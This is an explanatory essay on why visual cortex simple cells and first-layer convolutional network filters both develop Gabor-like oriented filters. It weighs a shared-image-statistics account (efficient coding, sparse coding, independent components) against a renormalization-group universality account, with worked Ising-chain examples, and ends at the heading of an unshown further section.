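# Why different networks and visual cortex learn similar features: shared data statistics or renormalization-group universality

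## What has to be explained, and what do the two explanations claim?

Convergent features are similar features that arise in systems with different starting points, architectures or origins. The standard example comes from vision. Many neurons in the primary visual cortex (V1), the first area of the cerebral cortex to receive visual input, respond to a short edge or bar at a particular angle in a small part of the visual field. Artificial neural networks trained to classify photographs start from random numbers and have little in common with brain tissue, yet their first layer develops similar detectors. Networks with different designs and different random starting numbers also develop them.

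There are two main explanations for this. One is that the learners learn from similar images, with similar computational limits and goals. The other comes from statistical physics, where very different materials behave identically near certain phase transitions because their microscopic differences stop mattering at large scales. The second explanation needs more background, but both require a precise account of what has converged.

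### Oriented receptive fields in the cortex

The receptive field of a visual neuron is the region of the retina, or of the visual field, in which light can change the neuron's firing. Hubel and Wiesel (1962), in *Receptive Fields, Binocular Interaction and Functional Architecture in the Cat's Visual Cortex*, mapped these fields in 40 anaesthetized cats. They projected spots, slits and edges of light onto a screen 1.5 metres from the cat and recorded the impulses of single cells in the cortex with a tungsten electrode. Cells in the retina and in the relay station between eye and cortex have round fields, with a central disc where light excites the cell and a surrounding ring where light inhibits it, or the reverse. A bar of light across such a field has roughly the same effect at any angle.

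Hubel and Wiesel classed 233 of their 303 cortical cells as "simple". A simple cell also has excitatory and inhibitory regions, but they lie side by side with straight, parallel boundaries. The effects of light add up within a region and cancel between the two kinds of region, so the cell barely responds to a uniformly bright screen. The best stationary stimulus is a slit that just fills the excitatory strip or, for cells with only two regions, an edge that falls exactly on the boundary. Turning the slit by more than 5 to 10 degrees usually cut the response sharply or abolished it. Different cells preferred different angles, and no angle seemed more common than the rest. The count of 233 is slightly uncertain, because Hubel and Wiesel studied 117 of these cells mainly with moving stimuli and allowed that some might have proved more complex on further study.

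Ringach (2002), in *Spatial Structure and Symmetry of Simple-Cell Receptive Fields*, obtained more exact pictures for primates by showing macaque monkeys a rapid sequence of striped patterns that varied in angle, stripe width and position. Correlating a cell's impulses with the patterns shown just before them gives each pattern a weight, and the weighted sum of the patterns is an image of the receptive field. An eye movement of only 2 minutes of arc would seriously corrupt such an image, so Ringach kept only 70 of 107 measurements.

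A Gabor function, which is a sinusoidal stripe pattern multiplied by a Gaussian bump, fits most of these fields well. In Ringach's form, with slightly simpler symbols, it is

g(x, y) = A · exp(−u²/2σ₁² − v²/2σ₂²) · cos(2πf·u + φ)

where u and v are the coordinates x and y after a shift and a rotation:

u = (x − x₀) cos θ + (y − y₀) sin θ

v = −(x − x₀) sin θ + (y − y₀) cos θ

The point (x₀, y₀) is the centre of the field. The angle θ sets the orientation, with u running across the stripes and v along them. The frequency f is the number of stripe cycles per degree of visual angle, or per pixel in a network. It is typically about 4 cycles per degree for macaque cells that serve the region near the centre of gaze, which puts neighbouring excitatory and inhibitory stripes 7.5 minutes of arc apart. The widths σ₁ and σ₂ set how far the Gaussian extends across and along the stripes, and A is the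 overall strength. The phase φ shifts the stripes relative to the Gaussian. At φ = 0 a stripe sits in the middle with matching flanks, which makes a bar detector, and at φ = π/2 a boundary between stripes sits in the middle, which makes an edge detector.

Eight parameters allow many shapes that do not seem to occur in V1. The products σ₁f and σ₂f give the number of cycles that fit within the Gaussian in each direction, so they describe a field's shape regardless of its size. When both are small, the field is a blob with hardly any preferred angle, and when both are large, it has several long stripes. Ringach found that the macaque cells lie roughly along a single curve in the plane of these two numbers, and that earlier measurements from cats fall close to it. The cells' phases also cluster near the bar-like and edge-like values. An explanation of V1 should ideally account for this restricted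 family of shapes as well as the existence of edge detectors.

Calling a filter Gabor-like is also a judgement, because the percentage that qualifies depends on how close a fit is required. *The development of active binocular vision under normal and alternate rearing conditions*, a simulation study, required a summed squared error of at most 0.2 between the receptive field and its best Gabor fit, and more than 96% of the fields met this criterion in the healthy condition.

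### The first layer of a convolutional network

A colour photograph reaches a network as a grid of numbers, three for each pixel. A convolutional filter is a much smaller grid of weights. The network lays the filter over one patch of the image, multiplies each weight by the number underneath, and sums the products. It then moves the filter along and repeats the operation with the same weights, until it has a map of responses for the whole picture. For an image I and a filter w of one colour channel, the response at position (i, j) is

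r(i, j) = Σ w(a, b) · I(i + a, j + b)

where the sum runs over all positions (a, b) in the filter. The sum is large where the patch looks like the filter. This makes first-layer weights directly comparable with the map of a simple cell: positive weights play the part of excitatory regions and negative weights that of inhibitory ones. The comparison works less directly for deeper layers, whose weights apply to the outputs of other filters instead of to the image.

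Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton won an image-recognition contest in 2012 with AlexNet, a network with 96 filters in its first layer. Each filter covers 11 by 11 pixels in three colours, so it has 363 weights. Training started from random weights and adjusted them, along with tens of millions of others in later layers, to reduce classification errors on about a million labelled photographs from ImageNet. The training objective did not specify edges or stripes, but the trained filters pictured in Dive into Deep Learning's *AlexNet and Learned Image Representations* are mostly oriented edge and frequency detectors, along with blobs that contrast one colour with another.

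Once trained, AlexNet classifies images almost as accurately with a first layer made only of Gabor filters as with an unrestricted one. *GaborNet* (Alekseev and Bobe, 2019) restricted the first layer to Gabor functions and let training adjust their parameters. After one pass through the ImageNet data, the restricted network classified only 0.3% of test images correctly, against 6.3% for the ordinary version. After 25 passes it was ahead, 49.7% to 47.4%, and after 90 it was slightly behind, 56.0% to 56.7%. This does not show that the unrestricted filters *are* Gabor functions, because the later layers were trained together with the restricted first layer and could make up for some of what it lacked.

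### From filters to a hypothesis about features

Interpretability researchers, who study what trained networks compute internally, have turned the first-layer observation into a general hypothesis. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) define a feature as a direction in the space of a layer's activations, often a single unit, and a circuit as a set of features and the weights that connect them. Their third claim is that "analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks." They treat it as widely accepted that Gabor filters form in the first layer of vision models, and ask why the similarity should stop at that layer.

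Their own examples come from slightly deeper in the network. Curve detectors respond to a curved boundary at a particular angle. High-low frequency detectors respond to fine texture on one side of their field and coarse texture on the other, which often marks the edge of an object in front of a blurred background. Olah and colleagues found both in AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and ResNetV2-50, four image classifiers with quite different designs. They also report that low-level features recur in networks trained on Places365, a collection of scenes, instead of ImageNet. They call this evidence anecdotal, and they warn that the more systematic comparisons of the time could mislead, because two units can have highly correlated responses and still detect different things. For example, a fur texture detector and a dog body detector would have correlated responses.

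Olah and colleagues call their claim "universality", a word that also has a technical meaning in physics. In interpretability, feature universality is the hypothesis that different networks learn similar features, and it doesn't specify why they do. In physics, the term also implies a particular cause. Because the shared word can lead readers to assume that this cause applies to networks too, the cause needs to be stated exactly.

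### Coarse-graining and flow

A piece of iron contains too many atoms to follow one by one, and most purposes don't require it. The renormalization group (RG) removes fine detail a little at a time and tracks how the description changes. Greenspan, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability*, divide each step into two operations. Coarse-graining eliminates the degrees of freedom below some resolution by averaging or summing over them. Rescaling then expresses what remains in new units, so that one can compare the new description with the old. A theory here is a list of numbers, called couplings, that give the strengths of the interactions. Each step turns one list into another, and repeated steps trace a path through the space of possible theories, called the RG flow.

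Physicists often start with the one-dimensional Ising chain, because every step is exact. The chain is a row of spins, tiny magnets that point up (+1) or down (−1). A single coupling K, the interaction energy divided by the temperature, measures how strongly neighbours tend to agree; a cold chain has a large K. The probability of any arrangement is proportional to

exp(K·s₁s₂ + K·s₂s₃ + K·s₃s₄ + …)

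Now remove every second spin by summing over both its values. The spin s₂ appears in only two terms, and the sum over s₂ = +1 and s₂ = −1 gives 2 cosh[K(s₁ + s₃)]. If s₁ and s₃ agree, this equals 2 cosh 2K. If they disagree, it equals 2. A direct coupling K′ between s₁ and s₃ would produce the factors C·exp(K′) and C·exp(−K′) in these two cases, where C is a constant that does not affect relative probabilities. Dividing one case by the other gives exp(2K′) = cosh 2K, or

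K′ = ½ ln cosh 2K

The remaining spins form another Ising chain, with half as many members and twice the spacing. Rescaling here means counting the doubled spacing as one unit.

Starting from K = 1, successive steps give about 0.66, 0.35, 0.11 and 0.01. A chain that starts at K = 2 takes longer, with values of about 1.65, 1.31, 0.96, 0.63, 0.32 and 0.10. Both approach K = 0, where the spins are independent, so eventually one can't tell from the coarse description where the flow began. At any temperature above absolute zero, two spins far enough apart in a chain are almost uncorrelated, whether the coupling is strong or weak.

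In *Real Space Renormalization Group for One-Dimensional Ising Chains* (2024), each step transforms the Hamiltonian H, which gives the energy of every arrangement of spins, into H′ = R(H). A fixed point is a Hamiltonian H\* that this step leaves unchanged, so H\* = R(H\*). The chain has two fixed points. At K = 0, coarse-graining changes nothing because the spins don't interact. At infinite K, or zero temperature, all spins point the same way, and the remaining spins stay aligned however many are removed.

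For small K the formula reduces to K′ ≈ K², so a small coupling shrinks rapidly and the flow returns to the fixed point at K = 0. Physicists call such a perturbation irrelevant. For large K the formula reduces to K′ ≈ K − 0.35, so each step takes the chain further from the infinite-K fixed point. Temperature is therefore a relevant perturbation there, and even an arbitrarily small one eventually destroys the order. Marginal perturbations neither grow nor shrink, to a first approximation. Nelson and Fisher (1975), in *Soluble Renormalization Groups and Scaling Fields for Low-Dimensional Ising Systems*, found all three kinds when they worked out exact renormalization groups for chains with additional features such as magnetic fields, alternating couplings and interactions between second neighbours.

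"Relevant" and "irrelevant" thus have precise meanings only relative to a particular fixed point and flow. Someone who calls a detail irrelevant in this sense needs a calculation showing that it shrinks under that flow.

The chain also shows that convergence can be uninteresting, because everything flows to K = 0, where there is no structure left to share. Greenspan and colleagues expect that coarse-graining a neural network without limit would likewise reduce its description to meaningless noise. They propose stopping the flow at the scale where one measures the behaviour of interest, such as task performance.

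### Why different magnets share exponents

Unlike spins in the chain, Ising spins in two dimensions can line up over arbitrarily long distances, making the material a magnet. This happens above a critical coupling, or equivalently below a critical temperature. The critical coupling depends on the arrangement of the atoms. On a square lattice, where each spin has four neighbours, it is ½ ln(1 + √2), about 0.441. On a triangular lattice, each spin has six neighbours, so a weaker interaction is enough, and the critical coupling is ¼ ln 3, about 0.275.

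Other quantities, called critical exponents, do not depend on the lattice. They are the powers that describe how the system changes near the critical value K_c. As K approaches K_c, the correlation length ξ, the typical distance over which spins influence each other, grows without limit as |K − K_c|^(−ν), with ν = 1 on both lattices. Just above K_c, the magnetization rises as (K − K_c)^(1/8) on both lattices.

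The flow explains how the exponents can agree while the critical couplings differ. In two dimensions, removing spins creates new interactions between more distant spins and among groups of spins, so a theory needs many couplings and the space of theories has many dimensions. The critical theories form a surface in that space, which includes the square lattice at a coupling of 0.441 and the triangular lattice at 0.275. Coarse-graining moves both along the surface to the same RG fixed point, so the differences due to lattice details shrink. A small change in temperature moves the system off the surface, and further coarse-graining increases that displacement.

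The exponent ν then follows from the fixed point alone. Suppose each step enlarges the unit of length by a factor b and multiplies a small displacement δ from the critical surface by a factor λ. After n steps, where λⁿδ is about 1, the system is no longer close to critical and its correlation length is about one of the current units, which is bⁿ of the original ones. Eliminating n gives

ξ ≈ δ^(−ln b / ln λ)

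so ν = ln b / ln λ. Both b and λ describe what happens near the fixed point, and neither depends on where the flow started. The critical coupling is different: it records where a particular material crosses the critical surface, so it retains the details of that material.

Systems that flow to the same fixed point in this way form a universality class. For magnets with short-range interactions, the class depends on the number of spatial dimensions and the symmetry of the spins. Replacing a square lattice with a triangular one leaves the exponents unchanged, but going from two dimensions to one removes the transition at non-zero temperature. Universality in physics therefore includes a calculation that determines which changes affect large-scale behaviour and which do not.

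### The explanations side by side

The shared-statistics explanation holds that V1 and convolutional networks have similar filters because they face similar problems. Their inputs have much the same statistics, since photographs and retinal images both show a world of objects with extended boundaries. They work under comparable constraints, such as each filter covering only a small patch of the image. Their objectives overlap at least in requiring a useful description of the image. If such a problem has one good solution, or a narrow family of them, any effective learner will come close to it, whether by gradient descent or by evolution and development. Biologists call this convergent evolution. The most developed version of the idea for vision is efficient coding, the hypothesis that sensory systems represent natural inputs with as little redundancy or activity as their limits allow. To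 succeed, the explanation must specify an objective and constraints from which Gabor-like filters follow, given the images.

According to the fixed-point explanation, a cortex and a convolutional network are related roughly as the square lattice and the triangular lattice are. They differ in countless details, but those differences disappear under an RG flow, and the oriented filters are part of the common description that remains. This explanation needs a space of theories in which both systems are points, a coarse-graining step that acts on that space, a fixed point with Gabor-like filters, and a calculation of which perturbations shrink. Distance is the natural scale for a magnet. For neural networks, Greenspan and colleagues list several candidates, including network depth and the ordering of features by how much variance they carry, and they think researchers still have to discover the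 right one.

They also say that if a property like universality held, a network's effective features and their order of importance should not change wildly under small changes to the data, the initialization or the architecture. They limit this claim to a fixed family of models, which is narrower than a comparison between AlexNet and a monkey's visual cortex. They also see no fundamental reason why the space of neural networks must have the fixed points that universality requires.

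A training fixed point, a state at which learning stops changing the network, is not enough to establish a renormalization-group (RG) flow, which is a sequence of descriptions at coarser and coarser scales. Two training runs that settle on the same filters have converged in time, but this does not imply any coarse-graining.

The explanations lead to different expectations about experiments:

| Experiment | Shared statistics | RG fixed point |
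|---|---|---|
| Change the images, keep the architecture | Filters change in step with the statistics that matter for the objective | Filters stay much the same if the change is irrelevant, and shift to another class if it is relevant |
| Change the architecture, keep the images | Filters stay the same unless the new design alters the effective constraints or objective | Filters stay the same unless the new design introduces a relevant perturbation |
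| Change only the random starting weights | Same family of filters | Same family of filters |

Suppose we gradually blur all the horizontal edges in a set of training photographs. If shared statistics are responsible, the filters for horizontal edges should become coarser or rarer as the blur increases, by an amount we could in principle calculate from the altered images. If an RG fixed point is responsible and mild blur is an irrelevant perturbation, the filters should hardly change over some range of blur. The universality class would change only when a relevant property of the images had changed, such as a symmetry between orientations.

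Changes of architecture distinguish the two explanations less clearly, because both allow for some designs that preserve the filters and some that do not. The explanations differ in how to predict which designs preserve them. For example, shrinking the first-layer filters from 11 pixels to 3 leaves too little room for several stripes. On the shared-statistics explanation, this is a new constraint, and one can work out its effects by solving the optimization problem again. On the fixed-point explanation, one would have to show, before training the network, whether filter size becomes more or less important under the flow.

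Repeating the training with new random initial weights cannot distinguish between the two explanations. The curve detectors that AlexNet and VGG19 share cannot either, since both networks learned from ImageNet. Switching to Places365 is only a mild test, because it replaces photographs of objects with photographs of scenes, and both contain many edges.

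## Why does efficient coding of natural images give Gabor-like filters?

Efficient coding supplies the objective that the shared-statistics explanation needs. It began as an idea about nerve impulses.

Barlow (1961), in *Possible Principles Underlying the Transformations of Sensory Messages*, proposed that the relay stations along a sensory pathway recode their messages so that redundancy falls and little information is lost. If messages carry H bits on average and last T seconds, and the nerve fibres could carry at most C bits per second, then

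redundancy = 1 − H/(CT)

Redundancy is the share of the capacity that the messages leave unused. Barlow assumed that impulses are all-or-nothing, that noise is negligible and that a relay can vary only its average rate of impulses. Under these assumptions, reducing redundancy means conveying the same messages with fewer impulses.

Barlow's simplest example has two input fibres, A and B, and two output fibres. Suppose that in 1,000 short intervals neither input fires 900 times, both fire 60 times, A fires alone 35 times and B fires alone 5 times. The inputs then use 160 impulses. The code that uses the fewest impulses assigns silence to the most common case, two impulses to the rarest (B alone) and one impulse to each of the others, for a total of 105. No information is lost, because each input pattern still has its own output pattern. One output fibre now fires exactly when A and B differ,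 so it signals a relation that neither input carries by itself.

Barlow predicted that sensory neurons might respond to rather complex features, and that the recoding would depend on how often different stimuli occur. He did not derive receptive fields, and he offered the proposal as a guiding idea rather than a detailed hypothesis.

### Pairwise correlations leave the filters undetermined

The most obvious redundancy in a photograph is that neighbouring pixels usually have similar brightness. This shows up in the covariance matrix C, where each entry is the average product of two pixels' brightnesses after subtracting the mean. The eigenvectors of C are the principal components, the patterns along which image patches vary most, next most, and so on. They seem a natural choice of filters because their outputs are uncorrelated.

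Unfortunately, they aren't local. If the statistics are the same everywhere in the image, the covariance between pixels at x and x′ depends only on their separation, so we can write it as c(x − x′). Applying it to a wave of frequency k gives

Σ c(x − x′) · exp(ikx′) = exp(ikx) · Σ c(d) · exp(−ikd)

where the left-hand sum runs over x′ and the right-hand sum over separations d. The right-hand sum doesn't depend on x. The wave therefore comes out unchanged except for a constant factor, which makes it an eigenvector. The factor is the power of the images at that frequency. The same argument works in two dimensions, and on a finite patch it holds approximately, since the borders disturb the waves a little.

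In *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, Olshausen and Field (1996) computed all 64 principal components of 8-by-8-pixel patches. Hardly any resembled a cortical receptive field. The first few looked oriented only because each combined a small number of low frequencies, where natural images have most of their power. Images with the same power at each frequency but random phases gave components that looked identical, so the apparent orientation did not come from edges.

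Whitening asks for slightly more than principal components do: the outputs must be uncorrelated and also have equal variance. For a matrix W whose rows are the filters, the condition is

W C Wᵀ = I

where I is the identity matrix. Many different sets of filters satisfy it. Take two pixels of unit variance with a correlation of 0.8. The filters (0.527, 0.527) and (1.581, −1.581), which are rescaled principal components, whiten them. For the second filter, the output variance is 1.581² + 1.581² − 2 × 0.8 × 1.581² = 1, as required. But the filters (1.491, −0.745) and (−0.745, 1.491) also give uncorrelated outputs of unit variance. One pair measures the sum and the difference of the pixels, while the other measures each pixel minus half of its neighbour.

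The pairs are related by a rotation of 45 degrees, and any other angle would work equally well. Whitened outputs have the same variance in every direction, so rotating them doesn't change their covariance. For patches of 12 by 12 pixels, a rotation has 144 × 143/2 = 10,296 free angles, and the second-order statistics determine none of them.

*The "Independent Components" of Natural Scenes are Edge Filters* (Bell and Sejnowski, 1997) describes two extreme choices. Principal components each respond to a narrow range of frequencies but spread over the whole patch. Symmetric whitening, the analogue of (1.491, −0.745), gives filters with a centre one pixel wide and an opposing surround, like the round receptive fields of the retina. Neither choice gives oriented edge detectors. *Natural Image Coding in V1* (Eichhorn, Sinz and Bethge, 2008) points out that some researchers have obtained oriented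 filters from the covariance by also imposing locality or symmetry. The orientation then comes partly from the added constraint.

### The information in the phases

An edge is a sum of sine waves that all cross zero in the same direction at the same place. If we shift each wave by a random amount, the edge disappears, but the power at each frequency stays the same. The pairwise correlations between pixels also stay the same, because they contain the same information as the power. The alignment that forms an edge therefore appears only in higher-order statistics, which involve more than two pixels at a time.

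In *Natural image statistics and efficient coding*, Olshausen and Field (1996) demonstrated the difference between pairwise and higher-order statistics with a black-and-white picture of squiggly lines. They recorded how often each combination of values occurred in pairs of pixels up to 8 pixels apart, then flipped pixels in a new image until it had similar frequencies. The result contained no lines. When they matched the frequencies of whole 3-by-3 blocks instead, short oriented lines appeared, even though a block covers a much smaller area than the pairs did.

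To see how this information can settle the rotation, suppose that two independent sources produce the brightness of the two pixels. Each source is silent 90% of the time and otherwise equals +√10 or −√10, which gives it unit variance. In one imaginary world, each source mainly affects its own pixel and spills over onto the other:

x₁ = 0.894 s₁ + 0.447 s₂

x₂ = 0.447 s₁ + 0.894 s₂

In another, one source brightens both pixels and the other creates a contrast between them:

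x₁ = 0.949 s₁ + 0.316 s₂

x₂ = 0.949 s₁ − 0.316 s₂

Both worlds have unit variances and a correlation of 0.8, so a method that uses only pairwise correlations can't distinguish them. But recovering the sources exactly takes different filters in each: (1.491, −0.745) and (−0.745, 1.491) in the spillover world, and (0.527, 0.527) and (1.581, −1.581) in the sum-and-difference world.

In the spillover world, the sum and difference filters output (s₁ + s₂)/√2 and (s₁ − s₂)/√2. These outputs are uncorrelated but not independent, because they have the same magnitude whenever only one source is active. They are also less sparse than the sources, since each is non-zero 18.5% of the time instead of 10%. A common measure of sparseness is kurtosis, the average fourth power of a variable with zero mean and unit variance, minus 3. It is zero for a Gaussian and high for a variable that is usually near zero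 and occasionally very large. Here the wrong rotation lowers it from 7 to 3.5. We can therefore find the right filters by looking for either the sparsest or the most independent outputs.

This works only because the sources are not Gaussian. Independent Gaussian sources look the same after any rotation, so neither sparseness nor independence could favour one set of filters over another.

### Sparse coding

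Olshausen and Field turned the search for sparse outputs into an optimization problem. Their model builds an image patch I(x, y) by adding up basis functions φᵢ(x, y), each multiplied by a coefficient aᵢ. It then minimizes

E = Σ [I(x, y) − Σ aᵢφᵢ(x, y)]² + λ Σ S(aᵢ/σ)

where the outer sum in the first term runs over pixels and the other sums run over basis functions. The first term is the error in reconstructing the patch. The second is the cost of activity, λ sets its importance and σ is a scaling constant. One choice of S is log(1 + x²), which makes concentrated activity cheaper. With σ = 1, two coefficients of 1 cost 2 ln 2, or 1.39, while a single coefficient of √2, which has the same sum of squares, costs ln 3, or 1.10. Two other choices, |x| and −exp(−x²), gave similar results.

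For each patch, the algorithm holds the basis functions fixed and finds the coefficients that minimize E. After every 100 patches, it changes each basis function slightly, in proportion to the average product of its coefficient and the remaining reconstruction error. It also adjusts the functions' lengths to keep the coefficients equally variable. Otherwise the functions could grow while the coefficients shrank, which would lower the activity penalty without making the code sparser.

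Olshausen and Field first tested the method on artificial images with known components. The algorithm learned single pixels from images made of sparse single pixels, gratings that covered the whole patch from images made of such gratings, and Gabor functions from images made of Gabor functions. In each case the basis functions started from random values. So what the algorithm learns depends on the structure of the data, and Gabor-like filters are not built into it.

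For the main experiment, they took 16-by-16-pixel patches from ten photographs of natural surroundings in the American northwest, each 512 by 512 pixels. They flattened the images' power across most frequencies and removed the highest ones. After about 400,000 patch presentations, the 192 basis functions had stabilized. The vast majority were localized and oriented, and they covered a range of positions, angles and scales. Their kurtosis was 20, compared with 7.0 for random functions, and the reconstruction error was 10% of the image variance.

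On average, the learned functions responded to a range of spatial frequencies 1.1 octaves wide (an octave is a doubling of frequency) and were 1.3 times as long as they were wide. Simple cells typically respond to a range of about 1.5 octaves, and their receptive fields are about twice as long as they are wide. The match is reasonable for a calculation that used no measurements from the brain, although the learned functions are noticeably stubbier.

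### Independent components

Bell and Sejnowski approached the same problem through independent component analysis (ICA). This method assumes that a patch x is a mixture x = As of independent sources s, and looks for a matrix of filters W such that the outputs u = Wx are as independent as possible. Their algorithm passes each output through an S-shaped function g and adjusts W to maximize the joint entropy of the results, which measures how evenly they spread over the possible values. For two outputs,

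H(y₁, y₂) = H(y₁) + H(y₂) − I(y₁, y₂)

where yᵢ = g(uᵢ) and the last term is the mutual information, the amount that one output reveals about the other. Maximizing the joint entropy tends to reduce the mutual information.

Bell and Sejnowski trained their algorithm on 17,595 patches of 12 by 12 pixels from four scenes with trees and leaves. It learned 144 filters, most of them localized and oriented. Their outputs had an average kurtosis of 10.04, compared with 4.5 for symmetric whitening and 3.74 for principal components. All three sets of filters whiten the patches, so the higher kurtosis comes from choosing a particular rotation. Bell and Sejnowski also started from several random weight matrices and skipped the initial whitening, and got similar filters more slowly.

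The agreement with sparse coding is not fully independent evidence, because the two methods are closely related. The S-shaped function works best when the sources have sharply peaked distributions with long tails, so the algorithm effectively assumes sparse sources. Bell and Sejnowski suggest that their method and sparse coding produce similar filters because both find close to the sparsest possible outputs.

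The ICA filters mostly picked out very fine detail, whereas Olshausen and Field's functions covered several scales. When Bell and Sejnowski ran their algorithm on Olshausen's prepared images, they also obtained Gabor-like basis functions at several scales, so part of the difference came from how each group had filtered the photographs.

### How well do the predicted filters match macaque V1?

Populations can differ even when their averages agree. To compare whole distributions, van Hateren and van der Schaaf (1998), in *Independent component filters of natural images compared with simple cells*, photographed 4,212 scenes in woods, open landscapes and towns. They typically ran ICA on 120,000 patches of 18 by 18 pixels from 100 to 120 consecutive photographs. They repeated this for many subsets and compared the resulting filters with published measurements from macaque simple cells.

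The filters matched the cells in the distributions of four properties: the range of spatial frequencies to which a filter responds, the range of orientations, the length of the receptive field and its ratio of length to width. Statistical tests found no significant differences, with p-values above 0.26, 0.18, 0.68 and 0.47 respectively. These tests were fairly lenient. The error bars included the variation between subsets of images, and van Hateren and van der Schaaf had to scale the filter lengths to fit the cells, since the camera and the eye sample the scene differently, so the length test compared only the shapes of the distributions.

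The preferred spatial frequencies did not match (p < 0.001). Macaque cells prefer a wide range of frequencies, but nearly all the ICA filters preferred frequencies close to the highest that the pixel grid allows. The grid also produced too many horizontal and vertical filters, even when van Hateren and van der Schaaf rotated every patch by a random angle. They considered several remedies, such as requiring the filters to cover a range of scales or using more filters than pixels, but thought the model most likely needed moving images. In a preliminary analysis of video, many filters preferred low spatial frequencies, and these filters responded to faster motion.

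The filters also varied with the scenery. Photographs of a waterside with grass and reeds gave a different distribution of orientation bandwidths from photographs taken inside a wood, although the two sets did not look very different. The shared-statistics explanation predicts this, but it complicates the comparison with V1 because a monkey sees many environments, and one set of ICA filters may not be best for all of them.

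Ringach found a more serious mismatch when he fitted Gabor functions to filters from both theories, using ICA filters supplied by van Hateren and colleagues and sparse-coding filters from Olshausen. Both sets had more stripes than the receptive fields he measured in the 70 macaque cells described earlier, and both lacked the blob-like fields common in V1.

Much the same kind of ICA filters passed van Hateren and van der Schaaf's comparison but failed Ringach's, because the first looked at one property at a time and the second compared two-dimensional shapes. A blob-like cell may also respond to arbitrarily low frequencies. It then has no well-defined bandwidth in octaves, so a histogram of bandwidths can't represent it properly. The theories explained the typical oriented cell better than they explained the population as a whole.

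### Codes with more neurons than inputs

ICA uses as many filters as there are independent inputs, which is suspicious because sensory cortex has far more cells than incoming fibres, as Barlow had already observed. He argued that spreading the same information over more cells could reduce the total number of impulses, so that each impulse would carry more information.

*Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set* (Olshausen and Field, 1997) studied overcomplete codes, which have more basis functions than the input has effective dimensions. The functions overlap, and many combinations of coefficients can describe the same patch. The sparseness term determines which combination is used. This makes the coefficients depend on one another, so a function that fits a patch moderately well may stay inactive because another fits it better.

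Rehn and Sommer (2007) answered Ringach's criticism in *A network that uses few active neurones to code visual input*. Their network limits the number of active neurons instead of putting a graded penalty on activity, and it reproduces the diverse shapes of V1 receptive fields, including the blobs. This considerably weakens the case against sparse coding in general, because the earlier models could have missed those shapes due to their particular sparseness penalty and number of neurons.

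"Sparse" can mean high kurtosis, a low total of graded activity or a small number of active neurons, and these definitions lead to different populations of filters. The prediction is therefore weaker if the definition was chosen after seeing Ringach's data. Another problem is that the learning rule would require each synapse to have information about the receptive fields of distant neurons. So the sparse-coding result supports a claim about which code is best for natural images more than a claim about how the cortex finds it.

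### How much redundancy do oriented filters remove?

Eichhorn and colleagues measured how much a brain would gain from oriented filters, which none of these comparisons did. They calculated the multi-information of the filters' outputs, which is the sum of the outputs' separate entropies minus their joint entropy. It is zero when the outputs are independent, and ICA is designed to minimize it. Earlier estimates of ICA's advantage over simpler methods had ranged from less than 5% to more than 100%, so Eichhorn and colleagues used the set of colour images that had produced the largest estimate.

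Their baseline was whitening followed by a random rotation. Its filters have no recognizable shape, but on patches of 7 by 7 pixels they removed 4.07 bits of redundancy per output for colour images and 3.13 bits for grey ones. Choosing a better rotation added very little:

| Whitening filters | Extra saving, colour images | Extra saving, grey images |
|---|---|---|
| Symmetric (centre and surround) | 1.44% | 0.82% |
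| Principal components | 1.52% | 1.12% |
| Independent components (oriented) | 3.20% | 2.39% |

Each percentage is a share of the filters' total saving relative to raw pixels. The advantage of ICA stayed at around 3% for larger patches, so the small patch size wasn't responsible. In an image compression test that measured reconstruction error for a given number of bits, ICA did worse than principal components.

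Eichhorn and colleagues then tried a model of whitened patches that ignores filter shape. It treats all directions of the output vector as equally likely and describes only the vector's length, using two parameters. It fitted better than ICA, which had about ten thousand angles to adjust for the colour patches. For colour images, the simpler model needed an average of 1.67 bits to code each output, compared with 1.78 for ICA and 1.95 for random whitening. For grey images, the averages were 1.65, 1.85 and 1.94.

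The likely reason is that contrast varies greatly from patch to patch. In a high-contrast patch, most outputs are large in magnitude whichever rotation we choose, so no set of linear filters can make them independent the way the right rotation did in the two-pixel worlds above. Dividing the outputs by the local contrast would remove much of this dependence. Simple cells do adjust their responses to contrast, which van Hateren and van der Schaaf listed among the properties their linear model leaves out.

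Eichhorn and colleagues conclude that redundancy reduction is unlikely to explain orientation selectivity. This is persuasive for the simplest form of Barlow's hypothesis. If a random set of whitening filters achieves about 97% of the reduction, a small disadvantage elsewhere, such as longer wiring, could easily outweigh the remaining 3%. That advantage is too small to explain why V1 and artificial networks converge.

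The objection doesn't undo the derivation of the filters, however. The optimum is shallow, but Eichhorn and colleagues' own ICA still found oriented filters there. If whitened patches had no preferred directions, ICA would give an arbitrary rotation that differed from sample to sample. The direction-free model therefore can't fully describe natural images, even though it fits them better than ICA does.

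An efficient code can save energy as well as reduce redundancy. In Bell and Sejnowski's experiment, oriented filters more than doubled the kurtosis of the outputs, a measure of sparseness, relative to symmetric whitening. Because each active neuron uses energy, that difference might matter to an animal even if the number of bits hardly changes. The table also omits overcomplete codes, such as Rehn and Sommer's, because every method in it uses as many outputs as inputs. These replies explain the filters by sparseness rather than redundancy, and they would be stronger with a comparable estimate of how much energy or later computation the oriented filters save.

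Oriented filters can also emerge without a term for sparseness or independence. Mairal, Koniusz and colleagues (2014), in *Convolutional Kernel Networks*, trained a network to approximate a measure of similarity between pairs of patches. For patches x and y, the target is exp(−‖x − y‖²/2σ²), which is 1 when they are identical and falls towards 0 as they become more different. The network approximates it by

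Σ ηₗ · exp(−‖x − wₗ‖²/σ²) · exp(−‖y − wₗ‖²/σ²)

where each wₗ is a filter and ηₗ is its weight. A filter contributes most when both patches resemble it, so useful filters lie near patterns that actually occur in the images. The objective doesn't require the network to reconstruct a patch or to keep most filters inactive.

Mairal and colleagues trained 256 filters, initialized with random noise, on 300,000 whitened natural image patches of 12 by 12 pixels. They describe 197 of the filters as Gabor-like and the other 59 as harder to interpret. The result suggests that quite different objectives can produce the same family of filters because of the structure of natural images. But since they whitened the patches, the experiment doesn't show that a similarity objective alone would produce such filters from raw photographs.

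That helps to explain why a network trained to classify objects might share filters with a visual cortex that has other functions. It also makes the filters poor evidence for any particular objective. Gabor-like receptive fields in V1 are compatible with sparse coding, independent component analysis or similarity matching, so we can't tell from the shape of a typical filter which of these, if any, the cortex is optimizing.

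## Do networks learn these filters because of the images or because of the task?

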